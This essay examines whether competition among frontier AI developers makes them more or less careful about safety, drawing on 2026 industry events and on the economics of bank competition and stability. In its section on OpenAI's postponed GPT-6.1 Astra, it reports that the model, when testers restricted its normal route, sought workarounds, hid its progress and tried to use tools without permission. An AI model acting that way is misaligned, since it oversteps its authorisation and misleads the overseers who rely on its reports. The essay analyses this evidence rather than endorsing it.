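Anthropic committed immediately to the outside evaluators, whatever its rivals did, but Amodei left a slower pace to agreements that would also bind those rivals. Working with evaluators takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy, but it does not in itself delay a developer's next model, as a slower pace does. Gan's model would predict this choice.

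Altman replied the same day, agreeing on the need to pace the frontier. He said this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). He also promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote only "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a supporter. Other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that companies could not ensure safety on their own (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

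Most of this agreement required no sacrifice from the executives. Musk's three words did not commit xAI to any action, though Altman's promise of access was specific enough for outsiders to check later. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader gives up less than its rivals when everyone slows down, so Amodei's proposal is not evidence that Anthropic would sacrifice its position for safety, even if his fears are sincere.

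### Two launches on one day

Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within hours of each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) describes the launches as part of a price war. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40 per cent less to run than the two-month-old Opus 5, and Anthropic said the new model performed as well as its flagship, Fable 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper models in the same family as GPT-6 Astra, sold for half the previous generation's promotional price.

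None of these models was a major advance in capability, so neither company broke its promise about the frontier. Cheaper models can still give more people access to a dangerous capability. If a flagship model could help an attacker break into computers, an equally capable model at a much lower price would let the attacker make more attempts for the same money.

Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 had been through its most rigorous alignment testing so far, including evaluations by outside groups. It also gave the model the tier of safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and AI development that it had previously reserved for Fable 5.1. If this description is accurate, Anthropic tightened its safeguards while cutting its prices. Price competition evidently does not force a vendor to spend less on safety straight away.

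Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, told Fortune that the price war was reducing OpenAI's and Anthropic's ability to profit from their models. By the reputation argument, both companies could therefore later become less careful if low prices last, although investors' expectations of large future profits may delay that effect for years.

The timing of the launches is weaker evidence of rivalry than it looks. Two companies that each release several models a season will sometimes choose the same day by chance, and neither could have prepared its launch in a few hours. One may have moved its date by a day or two to share the other's publicity, but that would hardly affect safety.

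### The flagship that OpenAI held back

A week later, shortly before its developer conference on September 29, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model due to reach ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. The Chinese journalist 梁 (2026) reports in *你放假，AI在进化* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision. The model had made a large advance in complex reasoning, but it had missed OpenAI's thresholds for staying within what it was authorised to do and for telling users clearly what it had done.

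In some tests inside a closed environment, when testers restricted the normal way of completing a task, the model tended to look for workarounds, hide its progress and try to use tools without permission.

This is the best evidence of restraint under competition, because OpenAI said which thresholds the model had missed and withheld it a week after a rival released a new model. However, OpenAI still had other new models to sell during the delay. On the day of the conference it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said came close to Astra at coding and computer use for a fifth of the price. It released another model in the family, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26, according to its list of releases. By mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra was near the top of Epoch AI's index, so OpenAI went without a new flagship for at most seven weeks after the conference.

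Some bank analysts thought the delay made commercial sense. OpenAI was valued at $1.4 trillion and served large companies and governments, so a model that leaked or destroyed their data could have led to compensation claims, penalties and a lasting loss of trust. On this view, OpenAI held the model back because it had large future profits to protect and customers who could switch to a competitor. But the Hugging Face attack had also drawn the attention of politicians and the public, so a monopolist in OpenAI's position might have delayed the model too.

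Paying customers would also mind these faults, because a company that lets an agent into its accounts suffers directly if the agent exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces give firms a reason to prevent accidents involving their products but are too weak to prevent other catastrophic accidents, such as a model escaping during development and harming people who never bought it. Trout also thinks that a race for market share distorts how frontier developers divide their research spending. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and might gain from the insurance mandate that the article recommends, but the distinction between product accidents and other catastrophes fits the evidence on software patches and emissions tests. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore weak evidence of what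 OpenAI would do about a danger that its customers could not see or that would not harm them.

### What became of a copied safety practice

Amodei has long argued that safety can also produce a "race to the top", in which competition leads companies to adopt one another's good practices. Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators is a good test of this claim, because Altman named it in his reply and said that OpenAI would match it. Few other episodes connect one vendor's safety practice to another's so directly.

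OpenAI announced its programme on November 16, nine weeks after the promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its part as a six-week pilot. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices and review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a measure of success instead of doing the task).

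This is useful access, but less than Amodei's essay had proposed. Amodei wanted permanent evaluators with offices, badges and company laptops, who would report incidents and check both finished models and the processes that train them. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

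OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its obligations under September's White House accord and did not mention the promise.

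Competition probably helped bring evaluators into OpenAI, but the company was already discussing a slower pace, and the attack by its own agents had put it under pressure to reassure the public. The accord then gave it another reason to act. Anthropic's example is therefore a better explanation for the promise than for the programme.

This kind of imitation also has a weakness, because a rival can claim credit for embedded evaluators as soon as it has some, even if its programme falls short of its promise. Few customers will find out whether those evaluators can read internal messages. If a vendor gains most of the reputation from a limited version, it has little reason to fund the full one. Specialists such as Von Arx and Mowshowitz can expose the shortfall, but that puts pressure on the vendor only if people whose opinion matters to it notice.

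### Competition for staff

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) gives hiring as the main example of how the race to the top works. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

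The mechanism is plausible because good researchers are scarce and know more about safety practices than most customers do. A developer that loses five of them over one practice can see exactly what it has lost because of that practice. But the evidence comes from the head of the company that benefits from the story. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also suggests that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice influenced them. Rivals would then be responding to a partly false signal, though often with good results.

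Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company has the most influence on others, but it also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz thinks the extra influence does not justify the acceleration, especially since Amodei accepts that a company can still influence rivals from second place.

In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the danger, so a month removes about 8 per cent. Suppose Anthropic's lead persuades every rival to adopt a practice that makes a catastrophe 8 per cent less likely, but also makes dangerous capabilities arrive a month earlier, with a month less safety research done. The two effects would roughly cancel out. Nobody has measured either effect, so the calculation shows only that a small acceleration could undo a modest improvement.

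Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not. A company's own list of its sacrifices is weak evidence because it leaves out the times the company chose revenue.

### Why these episodes do not establish a cause

Frequent releases don't prove that vendors are racing. AI now does part of the work of developing AI, so even a monopolist would have more models to release than two years ago. Better automation can also shorten testing without making it worse. Suppose a vendor tested its models for 60 days in 2024, when its nearest rival was six months behind, and for 30 days in 2026, when the rival was two months behind. If automation had doubled the number of tests that staff could run in a day, the vendor would have run just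 as many tests in 2026, despite the closer race.

New laws could also explain changes in vendors' conduct. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards (reports on a model's capabilities and risks). An increase in published safety documents after those laws passed would therefore be poor evidence that vendors were competing on transparency. A decrease would be more informative because it would have happened despite the laws.

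The studies of emissions tests and credit ratings could compare markets with more and less competition. But frontier developers sell much the same general-purpose models worldwide, so there is no market with only one developer to compare against.

News coverage is also a biased sample. Journalists report leaked memos about rushed launches and flagship models that miss their dates, but they rarely hear about a vendor that quietly adds two weeks of tests. Failures are also better documented than near misses. OpenAI explained its testing of the flattering GPT-4o update because the update went wrong in public. A similar gamble that succeeded would probably have attracted no attention.

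### Data that would help

To measure how competition affects testing, researchers would need records of when each model finished training, when the vendor planned to finish safety testing, and when it actually did. They could then compare the number of testing days with the vendor's lead over its nearest rival at the time, measured in months of progress on an index such as Epoch AI's.

Suppose a study found that models less than a month ahead of a rival received 30 days of testing on average, and models at least three months ahead received 45. Competition might explain the 15-day difference, but so might an unusually careful vendor being in the lead. Comparing releases by the same vendor would rule out the second explanation. Comparing releases from the same few months would help remove the effect of better testing tools.

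Unexpected launches by rivals would give stronger evidence, because the vendor's schedule from the day before the launch shows what the vendor had planned to do. The comparison group would be models in testing at the same time that did not compete with the rival's new product, such as an image generator when the rival launched a coding model. These models would serve the same purpose as the fleet stations in the emissions study. The numbers below are invented.

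| Models in testing when a rival launches | Planned days | Actual days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete with the rival's new model | 40 | 33 | −7 |
| Do not compete with it | 40 | 38 | −2 |

Both groups lost some testing time, perhaps because the tests went well or managers were impatient in general. The competing models lost five more days than the others, and that difference would be the estimated effect of the rival's launch. If schedule changes had a standard deviation of ten days, researchers would need just over 60 models in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that size.

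It might take several years to accumulate that many models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra within five weeks in the autumn of 2026, but models from one family probably share much of their testing, so they should not count as fully separate cases. Release dates also don't show when the models were tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol only seven days after GPT-6 Sol, but could have tested it for months if it worked on both models at once.

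A vendor could use testing days badly or replace them with faster methods, so researchers would also need to know which planned tests it skipped, which known faults remained at launch, and how often the product caused harm afterwards. If a rival's launch led the vendor to cut five days of testing but the number of faults did not increase, product safety would not have suffered.

Vendors keep most of this information private, but embedded evaluators could collect it. A vendor could let them publish planned and actual testing dates a few months after each launch, when the dates would be little use to rivals. Evaluators at different companies would have to use the same definitions, especially of when testing begins, or the dates would not be comparable.

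Even then, the results would show how a vendor reacts when a rival gets close, not the effect of having more vendors. To estimate that effect, researchers would have to observe how other vendors changed their testing when a developer started or stopped building frontier models. Such events are rare, and developers often stop for reasons, such as a shortage of money or chips, that also affect their rivals' testing.

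## Why might competition make banks weaker or stronger?

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition pushes banks into risks that other people pay for. A bank lends out mostly other people's money. Its owners keep the profit if the loans do well, but if the loans do badly enough to ruin the bank, they lose only what they put in, and the remaining losses fall on depositors, or on the state if it has insured the deposits. The failures of American savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, caused losses estimated at $180 billion, or 3.2 per cent of GDP, according to *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000).

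*Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) reports that policymakers have widely believed since the Great Depression that more competition means more bank failures, and disputes that belief. Economists on both sides have built models that separate several ways competition can affect risk. They were not writing about AI, so applying their models to it is an analogy.

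### A bank with little to lose

Suppose a bank can make safe loans that earn $4 million this year, or take a gamble that earns $10 million half the time and otherwise destroys the bank. The gamble is worth $5 million on average to the owners. If a failure costs depositors or the state $10 million, the gamble is worth nothing on average to everyone combined, while the safe loans are worth $4 million.

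A bank that fails also loses its future profit, or franchise value, V. The owners therefore compare

4 + V for the safe loans with 5 + V/2 for the gamble.

They choose the safe loans only if V is more than 2. When V is 3, safe lending is worth 7 and the gamble 6.5. If competition cuts V to 1, safe lending is worth 5 and the gamble 5.5, so they gamble.

This resembles the earlier calculation about a vendor's reputation, except that a bank loses its future profits by going bankrupt rather than by driving customers away, since insured depositors have little reason to leave a reckless bank.

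Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested the hypothesis that American banks got into trouble in the 1980s because competition had reduced their charter value (another name for franchise value), and they had responded by choosing riskier assets and holding less capital. The idea is still influential. The San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* (2024) suggests that fear of losing franchise value could discourage risk-taking. De Nicolò (2025), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, rejects the hypothesis using recent American data, but finds that banks in standard models do have the incentive it describes.

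A risky loan that pays off can make a bank more careful. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) describes a hypothetical bank, FirstRisk, with little capital and almost no franchise value. It lends to a high-tech start-up because the bank's owners will lose very little if the loan goes bad. The start-up becomes the leader of its industry and a profitable long-term customer. FirstRisk now has franchise value to protect, so its owners will probably avoid further risky lending and build up more capital.

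By analogy, an AI start-up might rush out its first product to survive the year, then test its second properly once it has some steady customers. Anyone who looked only at the surviving start-ups would see careful firms. They would miss the start-ups that rushed out a product and failed, and the lasting harm those firms did to people.

Franchise value can come from a bank's own strengths as well as from weak competition. Demsetz and colleagues distinguish profits that come from rules keeping rivals out from profits that come from a bank's efficiency or its knowledge of its borrowers. Deregulation reduced the first kind, but it may have helped well-managed banks by letting them grow at the expense of badly managed ones. Similarly, an AI vendor that understands hospitals unusually well could have a lot to lose even in a crowded market.

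### Why a reckless bank can outbid a careful one

In Hellmann and colleagues' model, banks compete by offering depositors higher interest, which reduces the banks' profit. Suppose, for example, that safe loans return 8 per cent a year. Risky loans return 14 per cent nine times out of ten, and otherwise lose so much that the bank closes. The bank values a dollar of next year's profit at 90 cents today and has none of its own capital at stake.

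If the bank pays depositors 4 per cent, safe lending earns $4 a year on every $100 of deposits. The whole stream of profit is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = $40. Risky lending earns $10 nine times out of ten, or $9 on average, but the bank has only a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year. Its value is 9/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about $47, so the bank gambles. The same calculation for other deposit rates gives:

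| Rate paid to depositors | Value of safe lending per $100 | Value of gambling per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | $60 | $57 |
| 2.6% | $54 | $54 |
| 4.0% | $40 | $47 |

As depositors become more willing to move to the bank that pays most, the deposit rate gets closer to the 8 per cent that safe loans earn. Without regulation, strong enough competition in this model therefore always leads banks to gamble.

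A bank that plans to gamble also has more reason to attract deposits. At 2.6 per cent, gambling and safe lending are worth the same over the bank's lifetime, but this year gambling earns about $10.30 on each $100 and safe lending earns only $5.40. The gambling bank therefore offers a slightly better rate and takes deposits from its careful rivals. They can match the rate only by giving up some of the future profit that gave them a reason to be careful.

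The AI counterpart is a vendor that skips tests, makes more on each sale until something goes wrong, and uses some of that money to undercut vendors that test. Buyers who cannot see the difference choose the lower price, which can weaken a careful vendor even if it keeps testing.

Regulators usually try to restrain banks by making the owners put in some capital, which they lose if the bank fails. Suppose the owners in the earlier example have to put in an amount K. They keep all of it if the bank makes the safe loans and lose it half the time if the bank gambles, so the bank now stays safe if V + K is more than 2. A bank with a franchise value of 1 therefore needs capital of just over 1.

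But capital costs a bank more than deposits do, so holding it reduces future profits. If each $1 of capital lowers franchise value by 50 cents, the bank needs about twice as much capital to deter gambling. If each $1 lowers franchise value by more than $1, the requirement makes gambling more attractive. Hellmann and colleagues show that this can happen when banks give enough weight to the profits they will lose in later years. They favour combining capital requirements with a ceiling on deposit rates, although banks may then compete by giving away toasters or opening too many branches.

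An AI vendor that had to set money aside to compensate victims would also have more to lose from a gamble. But if setting that money aside were very expensive, it would reduce the vendor's future profits, leaving the vendor with less to protect.

Franchise value can also help to pay for a gamble. *Franchise value and risk-taking in modern banks* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2014) asks why many banks with exceptionally valuable franchises lost heavily on new financial instruments in the crisis. It considers a bank that borrows to invest in such instruments, and the more profitable the bank is, the more it can borrow. Suppose the bank with a franchise value of 3 can double the size of its gamble but can't find more good borrowers for safe loans. Gambling is now worth 10 + 1.5 = 11.5, compared with 7 for safe lending. A highly profitable AI vendor could likewise raise enough money for a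 much larger and riskier project than a struggling rival could afford.

### Borrowers who choose their own risk

The models behind the fragility view mostly cover competition for deposits. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) argue in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that competition for loans can reverse the result. A bank with few rivals charges high interest on its loans, which makes borrowers take more risk and the bank more likely to fail.

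Suppose a business borrows $100 and chooses between two projects. The careful one has a 96 per cent chance of paying $120, and the bold one has an 80 per cent chance of paying $122. If the project fails, it pays nothing and the business cannot repay the loan. The bold project is worse overall, since it pays $97.60 on average, compared with $115.20 for the careful one.

At 6 per cent interest, the business keeps $14 if the careful project succeeds and $16 if the bold one does. Allowing for the chance of failure, these are worth $13.44 and $12.80 on average, so it chooses the careful project. At 12 per cent interest, it keeps $8 or $10, which are worth $7.68 and $8.00 on average, so it chooses the bold one. The higher rate takes most of the profit from an ordinary success, so the bold project's extra $2 matters more. The business pays the interest only if it succeeds, so it does not bear the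 full cost of failing.

Other borrowers would switch at other interest rates, so each increase pushes a few more of them into bold projects. A bank with few rivals may accept the extra defaults because the borrowers who don't default pay more. Competition lowers the rate, and some borrowers return to careful projects.

The closest AI counterpart to such a borrower is a deployer that might go bankrupt. A start-up selling automated tax advice could owe its model vendor so much that only very fast growth would leave the owners any profit. They might then stop having accountants check the advice. If the model were cheaper, a smaller, more careful business would be worth running. A large hospital is different because it has to pay its AI bill even if the tool performs badly. It might use the savings from a lower price to have staff check the tool's work, or it might use the tool in more places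 where it is unsuitable.

In the later version of the model by Boyd and colleagues, banks can buy government bonds as well as make loans. A bank with very few rivals may then refuse to lend at all, because the interest rate it would want to charge would drive borrowers to such extreme risks that bonds are a better investment. That bank is perfectly safe, but businesses cannot borrow from it. The model therefore predicts that competition reduces failures only once there are enough banks. Similarly, a dominant AI vendor could have an excellent safety record if it allowed only a few trivial uses of its model.

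Competition may also make banks less selective about whom they lend to. *Bank competition and stability* (Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens, 2011) describes Wagner's extension of Boyd and de Nicoló's model, in which lower loan rates leave a bank with less to lose when a borrower defaults. The bank may therefore switch to financing riskier projects, which reverses Boyd and de Nicoló's result. Other models it reviews suggest that banks screen borrowers less carefully when competition reduces the profit from a long relationship. Similarly, an AI vendor that earns little from each customer might stop checking what customers plan to do with its model, or accept customers it would once have refused.

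### Banks that expect a rescue

Concentration may also make banks riskier because governments are reluctant to let a very large bank collapse. Return to the gamble that fails half the time, and let q be the chance that the state rescues the bank after a failure and lets the owners keep their franchise. Gambling is now worth 5 + V/2 + qV/2, and the bank stays safe only if

V is more than 2/(1 − q).

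With no chance of rescue, the threshold is still 2. With a 50 per cent chance it rises to 4, so a bank with a franchise value of 3 starts to gamble. With a 90 per cent chance it rises to 20. A dominant bank with a franchise value of 10 and a 90 per cent chance of rescue would gamble, while a small rival with a franchise value of 3 and no chance of rescue would not. Having few competitors gives the dominant bank more to lose, but the likely rescue more than offsets this.

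The result depends on what happens to the owners. If the state keeps the bank open but takes it from them, they lose V as they would in a bankruptcy, and the threshold returns to 2. Demsetz and colleagues note that the American deposit insurer typically looks for a buyer to take over a failed bank's assets and liabilities as a whole. Even then, some of the value disappears, because a new owner may not be able to replace the old bank's relationships with its borrowers.

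If hospitals could not work without one AI vendor, that vendor might expect public money after a disaster and so take more risks. A government could instead keep the vendor's models running under new owners, much like selling a failed bank. This would protect the hospitals without rewarding the people who took the risk, as long as the new owners could run the service.

Having many small banks does not entirely remove the problem. Beck and colleagues cite research on banks that are "too many to fail". A regulator may close one failing bank but find it best to rescue some or all of them when many fail at once. Each bank then has a reason to make the same bets as the others, because a bank that fails alone gets no help. Small AI vendors might reason the same way when choosing which developer's model to build on. If the most popular model failed, the government might help everyone who used it,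 while a vendor using a less common model would have to deal with that model's failure alone.

### Safer loans, smaller cushions

Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) accept that lower loan rates lead borrowers to choose safer projects. But lower rates also reduce the interest banks collect from borrowers who repay, which banks use to cover losses on those who default. A bank can therefore have safer loans and still be more likely to fail.

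In the invented example below, the bank has no capital, pays its depositors no interest, and loses the full amount of any loan that defaults.

| Banks in the market | Loan rate | Usual default rate | Default rate that ruins the bank | Ruinous rate ÷ usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 6% | 10.7% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 8% | 2% | 7.4% | 3.7 |
| 6 | 4% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 3.2 |
| 12 | 2% | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0 |

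With three banks, for example, a bank that has lent $100 loses $7.40 if 7.4 per cent of its loans default. It earns 8 per cent on the other $92.60, which is also $7.40, so any further default would ruin it.

When the number of banks rises from one to three, the usual default rate falls by two-thirds and interest by only one-third. A bank can then survive a year with 3.7 times the usual defaults, up from 1.8 times. As more banks enter, borrowers have little room to become more careful, but interest keeps falling. With twelve banks, a year with double the usual defaults is enough to cause a failure. The risk of failure therefore falls and then rises as banks enter, a pattern economists call U-shaped. The safest number of banks, about three in this example, depends on the figures chosen.

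Boyd and de Nicoló's conclusion is most secure when all loans default together. In that case, nobody pays interest, so a higher rate gives the bank no protection and only the frequency of such defaults matters. When defaults are only partly connected, as Martinez-Miera and Repullo assume, interest from good loans helps cover the losses on bad ones. The interest lost by charging lower rates can then outweigh the benefit of borrowers' greater care.

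An AI vendor's profit margin could serve as a similar cushion. Suppose lower prices let deployers use a model more carefully, so that each has fewer accidents. The vendor would also earn less from the deployers that have no accidents, leaving it less money to compensate the others or repair the product. A healthy margin may cover accidents that come from separate mistakes by different deployers, but even a large margin may not be enough if one fault in the model harms every deployer in the same week.

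Thin margins can also make a firm more careful without making it more stable. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* models banks that respond to a greater threat of failure by making safer loans, but still fail more often because the lost income outweighs the benefit of the safer loans. Similarly, an AI vendor might test its product more thoroughly because it could not survive a scandal. Its product would cause less harm, but its customers would be more likely to lose their supplier.

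## What happened to banks when competition rose?

In theory, competition can weaken banks, strengthen them, or strengthen them up to a point and then weaken them. Taken together, studies of banks in many countries and several periods since the 1860s find almost no average effect. But two of the most carefully designed studies find that competition made banks considerably riskier, while other good studies find that it made them safer. The results differ partly because researchers measure competition and stability in different ways.

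### Measuring competition

A bank's Lerner index is the gap between its price and its marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), divided by the price. Suppose a bank earns $6 a year on each $100 of assets, and another $100 of assets would cost it $4.50 a year. Its index is (6 − 4.50)/6 = 0.25. A bank in a perfectly competitive market scores 0, and a higher score means more power over prices.

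Unless prices are adjusted for risk, the index can make a bank with risky borrowers look like a bank with market power, because the bank charges those borrowers more to cover the loans that go bad. Havránek and Žigraiová (2015), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, note that the index depends heavily on this adjustment.

Two other measures also use prices, costs and profits. The H-statistic shows how much a bank's revenue changes when its input prices change. Under perfect competition, a 10 per cent rise in all input prices raises revenue by 10 per cent. The Boone indicator shows how strongly profits depend on efficiency. They depend on it more when competition is strong, because efficient banks then take more business from inefficient ones.

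Concentration is easier to calculate because it needs only market shares, but it can rise even when competition increases. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) cites earlier research showing that American banking became more concentrated after states removed barriers to competition. A study that measured competition by concentration would have recorded a fall in competition.

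Researchers can also look at entry rules, the laws that determine who may open a bank and where. These rules reflect the threat of new rivals, which may affect a bank even before it has any. But governments may change the rules in response to how banks are doing. If a state lets in outside banks when its own are in trouble, competition will seem to have caused the trouble.

### Measuring stability

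The most common measure of a bank's stability is its Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + equity as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of the return on assets.

Equity is the owners' money, which absorbs losses first. Take a bank with equity of 9 per cent and a typical return of 1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Its Z-score is (1 + 9)/0.5 = 20, so its return would have to fall 20 standard deviations below normal to wipe out the equity. This can overstate the bank's safety because the score comes from the bank's own accounts, and banks tend to smooth their reported profits. It also doesn't account for several bad years in a row.

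Other researchers count bad loans, which borrowers have stopped repaying, or record whether a country had a banking crisis. Some use share prices, which respond faster than banks' accounts but exist only for banks listed on a stock exchange.

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whether competition made banks safer, depending on whether they count bad loans or measure how close banks are to failure. In the previous section's example of loan rates and defaults, going from three banks to twelve reduced defaults but left each bank closer to failure.

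### An average near zero

Havránek and Žigraiová collected 598 estimates from 31 studies. To compare them, they converted each into a partial correlation, which shows how closely competition and stability move together when the other factors in the study stay the same. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive number means that more competition goes with more stability. The formula is

t/√(t² + df),

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and df is roughly the number of observations. An estimate with a t of 2, just enough for statistical significance, gives a correlation of only 0.02 if the study has 10,000 observations.

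The average of all 598 estimates was −0.001, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.023. On a scale based on about 22,000 estimates from across economics, 0.07 counts as small, so even an effect at either end of that interval would be negligible.

They also looked for publication bias, which arises when researchers hold back results they find inconvenient. Without this bias, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the precise ones. The imprecise estimates were instead skewed towards showing that competition harms stability, which suggests that some researchers had discarded results favourable to competition. Correcting for this moved the average to between 0.005 and 0.086, depending on the method, which is at most a small benefit from competition.

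The choice of measure also seemed to affect the results. Studies that used the H-statistic or data on recorded crises gave results more favourable to competition, while those that used the Boone indicator gave less favourable ones.

Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2019) checked these findings in *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"*. They reread the original 31 studies and re-entered the data, matching about 95 per cent of more than 25,000 values. They then added 762 estimates from 35 other studies, which also showed an average effect close to zero. The average for the combined set was again −0.001.

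The other findings held up less well. Support for publication bias was mixed. Of 13 further findings about how a study's data and methods affect its result, the replication supported two, found mixed evidence for four and found evidence against six, while one was hard to classify. The replication still found a link between the H-statistic and more favourable results, but not the link with recording crises. Small differences in data entry overturned several findings even when only the original studies were used. It is therefore much safer to say that the average is near zero than to say which measures raise or lower it.

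The average can also be near zero when competition has large effects. If the correlation were 0.2 in half the world's banking markets and −0.2 in the rest, the average would be zero even though competition mattered everywhere. Comparing only the extremes can miss an effect too, as in the loan example, where banks were about as fragile in a market of twelve as under a monopoly, but much safer in a market of three. Havránek and Žigraiová accept that positive and negative effects may offset each other, or that existing data and methods may be too weak to detect the relationship.

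Competition can make the same bank safer in some ways and riskier in others. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Almarzoqi, Ben Naceur and Scopelliti studied banks in the Middle East and North Africa. Where price competition was stronger, banks held more cash and other assets they could sell quickly, probably because thin margins left them unable to afford expensive emergency funding. But competition could also leave them with smaller cushions against losses and more bad loans. Among Islamic banks, which share profits and losses with their customers, competition was associated with fewer bad loans.

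### Concentrated and open at once

*Bank Concentration and Fragility* (Beck, Demirguc-Kunt and Levine, 2005) found that countries with more concentrated banking systems were less likely to suffer a systemic crisis, but so were countries whose rules and institutions made it easier to compete. Adding the rules to the analysis did not change the result for concentration, so the two seem to measure different things. This is evidence against the view, often held, that concentration and competition are opposites and a country must choose between a few safe banks and many competitive ones.

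The suggested explanation is that concentrated systems tend to have larger banks with more varied business, so trouble in one industry or region does less damage. If that is right, a country could have a few large banks and still keep them under competitive pressure by letting new banks enter. The findings are correlations between countries that differ in many other ways, and large banks may have survived because their countries were stable.

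For AI too, a policy on entry and a policy on size are separate decisions.

### How rules change the effect

Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens later compared banks' Lerner indices with their Z-scores to find out why the relationship differs so much between countries. On average, banks with more market power were more stable, and a one-standard-deviation loss of market power went with a 20 per cent lower Z-score. For the bank in the earlier example, that would be a fall from 20 to 16.

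They then calculated the effect for an imaginary country after a financial crisis, with generous deposit insurance and tight limits on what banks may do. The same loss of market power lowered the Z-score by 38 per cent, which would take the example bank from 20 to about 12. Insured depositors watch their banks less closely, and the limits confine banks to the same few activities, so they are more likely to take the same risks. Competition also did more harm where banks were already alike.

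A less obvious result is that competition did more harm in countries where lenders share information about who has defaulted before. The likely reason is that this safeguard already gives borrowers a strong incentive to be careful, so the lower interest rates that competition brings do less to improve their behaviour.

Beck and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Part of the link may come from arithmetic, because profit raises both the Lerner index and the Z-score. In the example, halving the bank's return from 1 to 0.5 per cent would lower its Z-score from 20 to 19 even if its loans stayed the same. That 5 per cent drop is much smaller than the 20 per cent they found, though profits that a bank keeps for years also build up its equity, which raises the Z-score further.

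Policy researchers have largely stopped looking for one answer in recent work. Calice (2025), in *Navigating the Competition-Stability Nexus in Financial Services*, proposes choosing policies according to where a country's financial system lies on a curve relating competition to stability. Marques (2025), in an OECD staff background note, *Balancing Prudential Regulation and Competition Considerations in Banking*, reads the evidence as showing that competition can support stability when regulators also impose suitable safeguards and failing banks can close in an orderly way. An average effect near zero would not justify that optimism by itself, but the view fits the finding that the effect depends on the rules.

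### When American states let in outside banks

A booming town attracts new banks and also borrows more, so researchers can't tell from a simple comparison whether the new banks caused the extra borrowing. A change in law can help if it exposes some banks to more competition than others for reasons unrelated to the banks' own condition.

For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states. From 1982, states let these banks in, each at its own pace and often from one state at a time. California opened to banks from six states in 1987, including Arizona and Texas, then to banks from Idaho in 1988 and Nevada in 1989. A federal law ended the remaining restrictions in 1995.

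Jiang and colleagues combined these dates with each bank's distance from other states. Banks tend to expand into nearby places, so when California opened to Arizona banks, banks in southern California faced a greater threat of competition than banks in the north. For each bank, the researchers added up the states whose banks could enter its market, giving closer states more weight. A state whose capital was 100 miles away counted about a third more than one whose capital was 500 miles away. This let them compare banks in the same state and year, so a recession that hit all of California could not explain the result.

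The study applied its measure of competition to 446 bank holding companies (firms that own banks) between 1987 and 1995. When a company moved from low competition (the 25th percentile) to high competition (the 75th), its share price became about 50 per cent more volatile, and its losses on its worst trading days rose by a similar amount. Profits and franchise values fell, as the theory that competition weakens banks predicts. Banks also earned more of their income outside traditional lending and lent more to customers they did not know.

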